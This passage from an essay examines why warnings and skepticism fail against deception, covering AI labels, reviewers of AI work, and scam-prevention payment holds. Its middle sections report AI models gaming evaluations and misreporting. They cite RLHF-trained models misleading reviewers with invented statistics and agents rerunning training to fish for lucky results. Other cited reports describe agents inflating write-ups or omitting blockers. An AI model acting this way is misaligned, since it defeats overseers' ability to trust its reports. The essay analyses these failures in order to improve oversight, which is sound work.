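Research on advertising supports the worry that people won't notice labels. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans studied paid articles that look like news, which must carry a disclosure. In their 2016 paper, fewer than 8% of 242 readers recognized such an article as advertising. An eye-tracking test with 60 people found that about 90% looked at a disclosure in the middle of the article, compared with roughly 60% at the bottom and 40% at the top. These results raise doubts about the EU code, which puts labels on published text above or near the headline, according to Dignited's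 *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content*. An unfamiliar "AI" symbol may attract more attention than the word "sponsored" did, at least until the symbol becomes common.

Dignited also reports that the EU tested its icons on users and that versions with clear text did better than icons alone. Even a viewer who spots "AI" in the corner of a video may not know whether the whole scene is invented or only the background was replaced. The code encourages signatories to provide that detail but does not require it.

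Much AI content has gone unlabeled. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a deepfake made with OpenAI's Sora to eight social platforms. The file carried metadata identifying it as AI-made, but only YouTube gave users any notice, in the video's description. That month the publication Indicator reported posting 516 AI-generated or AI-edited items on several large platforms, which labeled about 30% of them. Both tests came before Article 50 of the EU AI Act applied, and the Act doesn't require platforms to label what their users upload. The European Commission only encourages them to preserve existing marks.

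Labeling more fakes matters more than improving the labels. If platforms label 30% of fakes, half of viewers notice the labels, and a noticed label halves a fake's influence, about what the specific warnings on videos achieved, then the influence of fakes falls by 7.5% (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5). Labeling twice as many fakes would double that reduction to 15%, the same reduction as a label that removed all influence on viewers who noticed it. The assumptions about how many viewers notice a label and how much it reduces influence are generous, since an AI label is weaker than a warning that an item is fake.

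Labeling only some fakes may also make the rest more believable. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed in 2020 that when some false headlines carried a warning, people rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate than they did when no headlines carried warnings. They called this the implied truth effect. A viewer used to seeing "AI" on synthetic videos may likewise take a missing label as a sign that a video is real. She would then be more likely to trust videos from people who omit the label on purpose, whom she has the most reason to doubt.

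## Reviewers who know that an AI may mislead them

A label tells people something they might not have known, but people who review an AI system's answers, code or reports already know that an AI produced them. Their job is to look for errors, and they can reread the work without a caller pressing them to hurry, yet they still approve a good deal of work that is wrong.

A reviewer doubts the right item, and nobody talks her out of it. The third of the four steps is the hard one, because she has to turn a general doubt about AI work into a judgment about the piece she is reviewing.

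### How often experts defer to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both to attention in a 2010 review. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people skip their own checks most often when they have a lot on their minds.

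In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples, with 25% as the threshold that mattered. In 560 assessments with AI help, experts switched from their initial estimate to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and gave up a correct judgment in the other 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, but it made the resulting errors larger.

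Seven percent may understate the problem, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so there was no wrong advice to follow. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues avoided this in 2023 by giving 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 45% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

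*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. In several of the nine, paid online workers did tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In the other four, experts did their own kind of work. Expertise and a stake in the outcome therefore seem to help, though wrong suggestions misled the radiologists despite their expertise.

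### Training a model to win approval

Developers often improve language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. The developers want correct answers, but the training rewards answers that look correct to a rater.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects the people who review a model's outputs. They used small models from 2023, which are now outdated. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. People then reviewed outputs from before and after the training, without being told which were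 which.

The reviewers had good reason to be suspicious, because their task was to decide whether each output was right and they earned more for correct decisions. For the passages, 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could write tests and run the code.

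| Task and training signal | Rise in approvals | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, trained on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, trained on general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, trained to pass two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

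The outputs became barely more correct, if at all. In the first row, reviewers were wrong more often than chance.

Reviewers worked at least as hard after the model's training as before it. They used the full three minutes on the passages in both cases, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after the training and wrote slightly more tests. But the model's work had changed. Before training, it might start by defending answer A and finish by defending B, a mistake that readers easily caught. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent and included invented statistics or selective quotations.

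The student reviewers expressed more doubt about the programs but did not reject more of them. The model's training led them to rate more wrong programs as 75% likely to be correct, and hardly more as 100%. Wen and colleagues suspect that the students knew how hard the problems were and avoided declaring any program free of bugs. A reviewer who was 75% confident still approved the program, so the stated doubt did not change the outcome.

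Later work has weakened the claim about training. In 2025 Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reported serious bugs in the study's code, including one that cut short the passages given to the model, so that it often lacked the information to answer. When they fixed one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim. A model that isn't given the relevant text can only learn to sound right, and developers don't normally train models that way. Wen and colleagues also found that a model they rewarded for true correctness misled reviewers far less.

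The bugs matter less for the finding about reviewers. People who were paid to look for errors approved between 48% and 70% of the wrong answers, regardless of how the models came to make them plausible.

### Reasons that make a wrong answer look right

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, which might help a reader catch a mistake or might make the mistake more convincing. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 Americans to rate the truth of 20 statements from 1 to 5. After each rating, participants saw an AI verdict of true or false and could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong, which participants learned only at the end. One group saw only the verdicts, while another also saw explanations by GPT-3, an early language model.

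When participants rated news headlines, a wrong verdict alone raised their belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered their belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72.

The study's title also claims that false explanations persuade more than honest ones. They did move ratings further, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. But this might have little to do with lies being more persuasive in themselves. Someone who already believes a true headline has little to revise when an honest AI agrees, and much more when a dishonest one objects. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison in advance. The comparison between wrong verdicts with and without reasons is sounder, because both groups received the same wrong verdicts.

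Explanations were sometimes less persuasive when they were logically invalid, meaning that their reasons could all be true and the verdict still wrong. For example, one of the AI's false explanations supported a headline about an event called "Abort-a-Palooza" by describing a bus tour with a different name, which wouldn't prove that the event existed even if the tour did. Invalid explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than valid ones, but they reduced belief in true headlines about as much, so readers caught bad logic only some of the time.

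Readers with better reasoning skills were not significantly less affected by false feedback. Danry and colleagues measured those skills with a cognitive reflection test, made of trick questions whose obvious answers are wrong. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a false explanation.

Distrust of the AI seemed to protect people. When the AI gave only a verdict, someone one standard deviation less trusting than average moved about half as far toward believing a false headline. But participants rated their trust after the task, and those who had noticed bad advice would naturally have reported less trust. Resisting the false verdicts may therefore have caused the distrust, rather than the reverse.

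### Telling reviewers that the model can be wrong

Danry's participants had no warning, whereas reviewers in two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025) knew that the model was usually but not always right. That is true of most AI systems, and about what a careful reviewer would assume anyway. In one of the studies, reviewers researched the model's answers online, a sensible way to act on doubt, and came away more confident in them, including the wrong ones. People tend to start from the answer they are checking, and a search engine will usually return something that supports it.

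Generic warnings such as "AI can make mistakes" seem mainly to make people follow the AI less, whether it is right or wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes a trial in which 400 people answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimated quantities from images. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw highlighting on the model's least certain words, and some got advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each method reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but none reliably improved appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Some participants became more confident after following bad advice or rejecting good advice.

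A notice can reduce the number of wrong answers a reviewer approves and still do more harm than good. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer checks 100 answers, of which 80 are correct, and approves 72 of the correct ones and 12 of the wrong ones. A notice makes her warier, and she now approves 64 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. She approves two fewer wrong answers but rejects eight more correct ones, so the notice helps overall only if approving a wrong answer is more than four times as bad as rejecting a correct one. That may well be true of a drug dose, but it is unlikely for a restaurant recommendation. In the terms of the listening game, her response bias has changed but her discrimination has not improved.

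A hedge on a particular answer can work better than a general disclaimer because it may carry information about that answer. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI. When the AI began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. The benefit would presumably disappear if a model hedged every answer equally, since the hedge would then amount to a disclaimer.

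Stronger warnings about an AI change people's opinions of it more easily than they change its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a dilemma from their own lives with a chatbot that tended to agree with them, and some saw a banner above the chat throughout. A banner that said only that the chatbot was an AI made no detectable difference. Banners that also described its tendency to flatter, or the harm this can do, led people to rate it as less objective but left them about as open to its advice.

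Experiments that tell reviewers an AI may be trying to deceive them are hard to find, so it is unclear what effect such a warning would have on wrong approvals or the rejection of correct work. The closest evidence comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tested an interface that points out a model's manipulative tactics. Its participants were asking for advice, not reviewing work. Before a debriefing, those with the interface rated their intention to rely on the advice at about 3.2, compared with 4.2 for the 250 without it. After the debriefing, the second group's rating fell to 3.6. Pointing out the manipulation as it happened therefore seems to have reduced intended reliance more than explaining it later. But these are stated intentions, which can't show whether people would also have rejected good advice.

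### Learning from experience

Experience with an unreliable AI might make people more cautious even when a notice does not. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. The questions were hard. Each had two possible answers, and students in a trial run got only 47% right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the AI was always right, always wrong, or right half the time. The researchers used the fifth to measure how far people still followed it.

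When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned within four conversations which model to trust, following the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without the correct answers, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants rated the consistently wrong model as unreliable but kept following it.

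A person who does no better than chance on a question loses nothing by following an adviser she thinks is merely unreliable. She would need to know that the adviser was always wrong to benefit from doing the opposite. But real reviewers often work without feedback. A manager who approves an AI-written market analysis, for example, may never find out whether it was right.

People who scored high on "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, resisted best. This fits poorly with Danry and colleagues' result for cognitive reflection. The results may differ because a five-minute conversation gives people who like to argue a chance to do so, while a one-sentence explanation doesn't.

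### Reports that leave things out

The studies so far concern wrong answers. An AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps and then reports on it, can mislead a reviewer even if every sentence in its report is true.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), an October 2026 report from the research group Epoch AI, describes how the group gave two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, a large budget of computing time each to invent a new training method. Neither came close to a recent human method that it had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, and Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. Their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would eventually make a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints"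 (saved versions of the model being trained), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

The write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that those methods did little or already existed. Owen and Bye note that the text wasn't directly untrue. They are unsure how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence, but the cause makes little difference to a reviewer.

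OpenAI found a related problem in its own models the following month. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that similar scores on alignment tests mean developers are losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the models harder to control.

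Skeptical readers have trouble catching omissions. A reader can look up a claim she doubts, but if the text never mentions a missing file, she has no claim to check. A notice that AI can make mistakes prompts her to check the text, where she may find every figure correct and still not learn that the file is missing.

Doubt did protect Epoch AI, whose researchers checked each result and caught the inflation. But besides the write-ups, they had the transcripts of the agents' work, the training results, and a human method to compare them with.

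### Why doubt costs so much

Checking takes time, and the time often isn't worth spending. Let *e* be the probability that a piece of work is wrong, *d* the probability that a check would find the error, *L* the loss from approving wrong work, and *C* the cost of the check. The check is worthwhile only if:

*e* × *d* × *L* > *C*

Suppose 5% of reports are wrong, a careful reading catches half of the errors, and each error costs $1,000. A careful reading is then worth $25 on average, or half an hour of a reviewer's time at $50 an hour. A reviewer who needs two hours to read a report properly would be right to skim it or approve it unread.

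Stated skepticism raises a reviewer's estimate of *e* but does not raise *d*, which depends on what she can see. A persuasive author lowers *d*. Improvement in AI also makes reading less valuable. When *e* falls from 5% to 1%, the same reading is worth only $5, even though the remaining errors may be the subtlest ones. As with rare deepfakes, the reviewer also gets used to finding nothing.

In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 participants reviewed AI suggestions in a labeling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and when they had a more favorable view of AI. So attitude affected whether people corrected errors, but so did a little extra work, which affects skeptics as well.

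Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found the opposite in 2023, when participants solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made an answer much easier to check than to work out, for example by highlighting a path that participants could follow to a dead end. When checking took about as much effort as solving the maze, explanations didn't help. This may be why research on explanations looks contradictory. An explanation helps a reviewer who can use it to test the answer but misleads one who can only judge whether it sounds right.

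An agent's report usually belongs in the second group, because the agent that did the work also decides what the reviewer reads about it. The Arup employee had a similar problem when he checked a suspicious email by attending a meeting its sender had arranged.

### Tests

A reviewer can run a program instead of relying on impressions from reading it. The student reviewers in Wen and colleagues' work did this, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs usually failed the first.

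For example, on one problem in the study, reviewers approved the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, but not the untrained model's, which passed 58.3%. The trained model's program would have passed three tests drawn at random from the full set about 2% of the time (0.268³). But it passed every test that the reviewer wrote, because reviewers write simple tests and the researchers had trained the model to pass simple ones.

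Tests therefore protect a reviewer only if the author hasn't practiced passing that kind of test. The obvious remedy is to use many widely varied tests that the AI hasn't seen. Writing them takes much longer than ten minutes, although a company can reuse them. A reviewer who runs only the tests that an agent wrote for its own program has hardly checked it.

### Proof checkers

In mathematics, a proof checker removes the need to judge the author. It is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Mowshowitz mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude produced in November 2026. The hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof is written in the language of one such checker, Lean, so a mathematician who thinks Claude is dishonest can still accept it.

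A person still has to read the statement that the checker verified and any assumptions that came with it. For a famous problem, these are a few lines that experts have every reason to examine closely. For ordinary software, people can make mistakes when writing the statement. If someone asks for proof that a function always returns a list in the right order, a function that always returns an empty list would pass. Nobody knows how to write such a statement for a legal memo or a market analysis, so this kind of check covers only a small part of what people ask AI to do.

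### Doing some of the work again

Work that has no tests or formal proof can still be redone. A reviewer can pick items at random, do them from scratch without looking at the AI's version, and compare. If a fraction *f* of the items is wrong and she redoes *n* of them correctly, the chance that she finds at least one error is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of the items are wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has a 64% chance of including at least one wrong item, and checking 59 raises the chance to 95%. A fluent report can't change these odds if she picks the items herself after the work is finished.

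Sampling is good at finding common errors but bad at finding a single disastrous one. If one file in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, a sample of 59 files has only a 6% chance of including that file. Sampling is also useless for work that can only be redone as a whole, such as a new training method.

Many breast-screening programs get an independent second opinion by having two radiologists read every mammogram, with a further step to settle disagreements. In 2008, Paul Taylor and Henry Potts pooled studies of this practice, and also studies of older software that marked suspicious areas for a single reader. Two readers with a way to settle disagreements found more cancers than one reader and called back fewer healthy women. Using the software didn't clearly increase the number of cancers found, and it led to more unnecessary callbacks. The software's advice mostly made readers more inclined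 to call a mammogram suspicious, while a second reading added new information.

An easier way to keep reviewers' judgments independent is to make them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this and similar "cognitive forcing" designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Participants least liked the designs that helped them most, which is a problem for companies that want employees to use them voluntarily. The designs also helped people high in need for cognition more than others, and those people were already the hardest to mislead in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

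### A second party that argues the opposite

An opponent can do some of a reviewer's searching by pointing out what the first party left out. In a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, people answered questions about a passage they couldn't read, with help from experts who could. They were right 74% of the time when a single expert argued for an answer that might be wrong, and 84% of the time when two experts argued for opposite answers. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that human judges were right 88% of the time when AI models debated the answer, compared with 60% for people who had no help.

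Other studies have found less benefit. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues showed people arguments for both sides of hard reading questions, and it didn't make them more accurate. The format may explain the difference, since Parrish's participants could read some of the passage and had little time. In *Confirmation bias*, arguments for both answers made reviewers more accurate when the model was wrong but not overall, so they evidently made reviewers less accurate when it was right, since a reviewer who sees a good argument against every answer will sometimes reject a correct one.

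The same researchers also reanalyzed earlier experiments that had more encouraging results, and concluded that reviewers had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve, and most of these studies didn't test the harder case of a debate between two models that both know far more than the judge.

In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained an AI critic to find bugs in AI-written code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. Reviewers who worked with the critic found about as many real bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms. A reported bug is easier to check than a whole program because the critic has to mark its location.

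## Rules that delay or block a payment

Tests and independent second readings can protect a reviewer who never notices anything wrong. Some payment rules can similarly protect a person who is about to send money to a fraudster, because they delay or block the payment whatever the person believes about the caller.

### Singapore's restriction orders

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act lets police order banks to stop a person's transactions, even if that person insists on paying. In a speech to parliament, *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*, the minister Sun (2025) described two victims whom the police struggled to convince. A 64-year-old woman sent money for about two years to a man she had met online, who claimed to work on an oil rig and promised to marry her. Police and her family told her he was a fraudster, but she lost about S$400,000 before she believed them. A 33-year-old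 man lost S$200,000 to an investment that his online partner had recommended. After his banks and the police had warned him, he tried to borrow more from his parents.

The police gave these victims a specific warning in person, which is about as strong as a warning can be, but neither the police nor the banks had any legal power to stop them. Sun did not indicate that synthetic media played a part in either case, and the Act applies whether or not it does.

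Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, which took effect on 1 July 2025, lets police order banks to stop a person's outgoing transfers, cash machine withdrawals and credit. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025), police must reasonably believe that the person will transfer money to a scammer, withdraw cash for one, or borrow for one's benefit. The order must also be necessary to protect the person, and police may use it only after other ways of convincing the person have failed. It goes to Singapore's seven major retail banks, and to others if police suspect that the person will pay from an account there.

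An order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it up to five times, for a maximum of 180 days. It then lapses, even if the person still intends to pay. The person can apply to the police for money to cover living expenses and bills, or appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final. The order stays in force during an appeal. Sun said the head of the police's Commercial Affairs Department, or a deputy, would approve each order, so the police decide both the order and any appeal, without a court.

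Sun expected five to ten orders a month, which implied between 38 and 75 in the first seven and a half months. Police issued 12. By 15 February 2026, police had lifted one because they judged the person was no longer at risk, two had reached the 180-day limit, and nine were still in force, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). It is unclear whether the two people whose orders expired then paid the scammers.

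The low number of orders may mean that persuasion usually works, perhaps because police can now threaten an order, or that most frauds are over before the police hear of them. Warnings are far more common than orders. According to the Singapore Police Force, authorities sent over 32,800 text alerts to more than 26,000 victims in 2025. The force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) estimates that interventions with victims prevented at least S$127.1 million in losses in the first half of 2026, when victims lost S$410.6 million. Any estimate of prevented losses depends on a guess about how much more the victims would have sent.

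An order doesn't cover cryptocurrency exchanges, remittance companies or e-wallets, and it can't stop a relative from lending the victim money.

### Whose money is it?

About 90% of respondents to the government's consultation supported the proposals, but a minority objected that they intruded on people's autonomy. Poa (2025), in *Speech on Protections from Scams Bill by NCMP Hazel Poa*, made the fullest case for this objection, although she supported the bill's aims. She argued that account holders have a right to decide what happens to their own money, and proposed letting them opt out if they applied in person, attended a counselling session and waited 30 days. She also worried that victims could become desperate if police stopped them from sending money to someone they loved, and wanted police to consider a social worker's view before issuing an order.

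Sun replied that the orders are temporary and a last resort, and that once the limit passes "the responsibility must lie with the individual." She pointed out that relatives, and sometimes public funds, support victims afterward. She rejected the social worker requirement because police must act quickly, though victims can ask to speak to a victim care officer.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that an official may pull back a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is only possible, the official should warn him and let him choose. The woman in Sun's example wanted to send money to her fiancé, who didn't exist, so stopping her arguably served her own wishes. But unlike Mill's man, she had heard the warning and rejected it.

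The government's case is helped by the fact that the police and the victim disagree about a fact, not about whether love is a good use of her savings. The police can often establish whether the man on the oil rig exists, and she may be unable to. But if the police are mistaken, an innocent person has to convince the police's own commissioner while her accounts stay frozen.

An opt-out would respect autonomy most if people chose it long before any fraud, because during one the fraudster may be making the choice. Goh (2026) told parliament in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* that scammers already coach victims on what to tell bank staff. Poa's 30-day wait would defeat many quick frauds, but it wouldn't have helped a woman who kept paying for two years.

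The orders could also be narrower. They stop all payments, including ordinary bills, and several members of parliament asked for spending limits instead. The banks said limits would require significant changes to their systems, and the government decided not to make them a priority. Ten of the first 12 people under an order asked for money for daily expenses, and police approved all ten requests.

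In September 2026 the government proposed adding account disabling orders to the Act. As Goh explained, police could have an account disabled for 30 days, with one extension of up to 30 more, if they suspected that scammers were using it or would use it. This would block the recipient instead of the victim, so it largely avoids the objection that people have a right to spend their own money. But an innocent account holder could lose access on suspicion alone.

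### Holding a payment in the UK

Since 30 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains that a firm must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. These grounds need a factual basis, and an unusual payment isn't enough in itself. The firm should use the time to contact the customer or others, such as the police, and must pay any interest or late fees that the hold causes.

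The British power is much narrower than Singapore's. It covers one payment at one firm, and a customer who still wants to pay after four days may be able to. Firms told the regulator that a customer who trusts the fraudster may respond to a refusal by paying through another provider. The regulator said firms may use the hold to try to talk the customer out of paying.

It is hard to tell how well the holds work. The Treasury doesn't collect data on how often firms use them, according to HM Treasury's *Payments* (2026), a reply to a parliamentary question. There is more evidence on a related rule. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into paying, which gives the firms a reason to stop such payments. Losses to this kind of fraud over Faster Payments, the UK's main instant payment system, fell by around 21%, or £73 million a year, according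 to Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*. But UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted a 19% rise in this kind of fraud in 2025, and argues that figures based on when victims paid are incomplete. Frontier Economics' estimate also covers the reimbursement rule as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of holds. Its *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that stronger controls seemed to have made some payments more cumbersome, but found limited evidence of wider harm.

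### How a delay differs from a warning

A warning works only if the person feels doubt before paying, while the caller is trying to remove it. People often discover a lie only later, and a delay gives them a chance to stop the payment when they do. For example, a colleague may ask about the transfer, the caller may demand more, or the son being impersonated may phone home.

More than half of UK scam victims paid within 30 minutes, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Simply being aware is no longer sufficient protection*, a TechRadar article. This headline figure is a rough guide because it covers only people who paid, leaving out anyone who thought for half an hour and then refused. Still, even a one-day hold would last far longer than most of these victims took to pay.

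A hold saves the money only if somebody recognizes the fraud before it ends. Suppose a victim has the same chance of realizing the truth each day, and takes *m* days on average. A hold of *h* days then saves this share of victims:

1 − e^(−*h*/*m*)

If victims take two days on average to recognize the fraud, a four-day hold saves about 86% of them. If they take 30 days, it saves about 12%. For people like the woman with the fiancé on the oil rig, who might take two years, even a 180-day order would save only about 22%, unless the police use the time to persuade them. Short holds suit frauds that depend on urgency, such as a cloned voice asking for bail money. The finance director in Singapore who paid for a fake restructuring recognized the fraud the next day, so a two-day hold would have stopped his first payment.

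Delays also hold up payments for genuine emergencies, and they are unpopular. In a poll reported by FF News, three quarters of UK adults didn't think that delaying some payments for up to 72 hours was an effective way to prevent fraud. But only a third said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying, and a hold works even on customers who skip the warnings or think the delay is pointless.

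A second approver helps for a similar reason, since the fraudster hasn't spent an hour winning that person's trust. If a fraudster has a one-in-three chance of fooling each of two people who judge independently, the chance of fooling both is one in nine. But independence is hard to achieve. In the US$36.3 million fraud in Singapore, the chief financial officer arranged the money because his real boss told him to, so having a second person involved added no protection. An approver has to check with the supposed source of the request, not just with the colleague who passed it on.

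### Callbacks and code words for every request

People usually think of a callback as a response to a suspicious call, so it fails when the call doesn't seem suspicious. The victim of the fake conference with Singapore's prime minister contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet only after transferring at least S$4.9 million, according to the Singapore Police Force. Under a rule requiring a callback before any payment, he would have had to make that contact before transferring the money.

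A rule that applies to every request also avoids implying that the caller is an impostor, and it can take little time to follow. If a company adds 20 new bank accounts a month and each verification call takes five minutes, the calls take less than two hours a month.

A code word is a secret that a family or team agrees on in advance, which a caller must give before anyone sends money. It helps when a callback is impossible, for instance because the caller says he has lost his phone, since voice cloning copies how someone sounds, not what he knows. But a mother has to ask for the word while her apparent son is crying, and refuse him if he says he is too upset to remember it, even though her real son might forget it too.

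Published tests of whether people keep to callback rules or code words are hard to find, and the nearest evidence comes from hospitals. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unfamiliar caller pose as a doctor and tell 22 nurses to give a patient twice a drug's labeled maximum dose. Hospital policy forbade orders by phone, yet 21 of them set out to give the drug before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, 31 said they would refuse.

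In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar test with a drug that nurses knew well, and let them consult colleagues. This time 16 of 18 didn't comply. The two studies differ in several ways, but they suggest that a written rule offers weak protection against a confident voice of authority, and that people resist better when they understand the danger and have someone to ask. A company can go further and set its payment software to hold every payment until a second employee has recorded the callback.

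Banks can also verify their own calls so that customers don't need to call back. Singapore's major retail banks now send a notification through their apps when they phone a customer. The customer still has to notice when the notification is missing, and a fraudster can make up an excuse for its absence.

### Help during the call

Software could also prompt people to doubt a caller at the right moment. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 98 people listen to a simulated fraud call from a supposed prosecutor and rate their suspicion at five points. One group got no help, another got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and throughout the call the third got AI predictions of what the caller would say next.

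Without help, average suspicion fell from 5.07 at the start to 4.43 at the end. It ended at 5.63 with the single warning and 5.73 with continuous help. Both kinds of alert therefore seem to have kept people suspicious during the exchange, whereas the Arup employee lost his doubts. Kim and colleagues favor continuous help, but the two alert groups differed by only 0.10 at the end. Just before the single warning, the group due to receive it was slightly less suspicious than the unaided group (3.87 against 4.13), so the later difference probably came from the alert.

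The participants knew that the caller might be a scammer, did not talk to him and had no money to lose. The experiment measured suspicion, but suspicious people can still pay.

False alarms would be a problem in daily use. In tests where half the calls were scams, the best version of the system wrongly flagged about 2% of genuine calls. If only one call in 1,000 were a scam, about one alert in 21 would be right. That is much better than the human listeners managed with recorded speech, but people may still learn to ignore the alerts.

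Another safeguard makes the caller prove that the face on the screen is real. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested software that asks a person on camera to perform random actions and looks for signs of a face swap. Six volunteers recorded 108 live sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 with another person's face. Overall, the software detected fakes better when people performed the actions than when they held still, though not every action helped. The complete system missed 2 of the 72 fakes and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions.

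Those error rates come from a test with six volunteers and two face-swapping programs, and they could be quite different elsewhere. Firc and colleagues recommend retesting the challenges as the attack tools change. Rejecting one genuine person in nine would be intolerable if the rejection were final, but it is less serious if it only triggers a callback. The test also checks only whether the face is real, so it would not catch a fraudster who uses their own face.

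### Teaching doubt instead

Most employers rely on training, which leaves the decision to the employee. In 2025 Grant Ho and colleagues reported an eight-month randomized experiment with more than 19,500 employees of a large US health-care organization. They sent ten rounds of simulated phishing emails and gave immediate training to employees who clicked on a link, except those in a comparison group. On average, trained employees fell for later emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Most employees spent very little time on the training, which may explain part of the result.

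The email's content mattered far more. About 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update a password, but about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. An attacker can easily cancel out a 1.7-point gain by choosing the more effective email.

An email is a weaker test than a live call, and practice with realistic calls might teach more. In a six-month exercise in Singapore in 2026, automated callers used scripts from real scams on about 5,000 volunteers, but it is not known whether the volunteers now resist real fraudsters better. Training might also work better if it taught people a rule to follow instead of general wariness. The list of secrets gave the secretaries in the Lisbon phone experiment such a rule.
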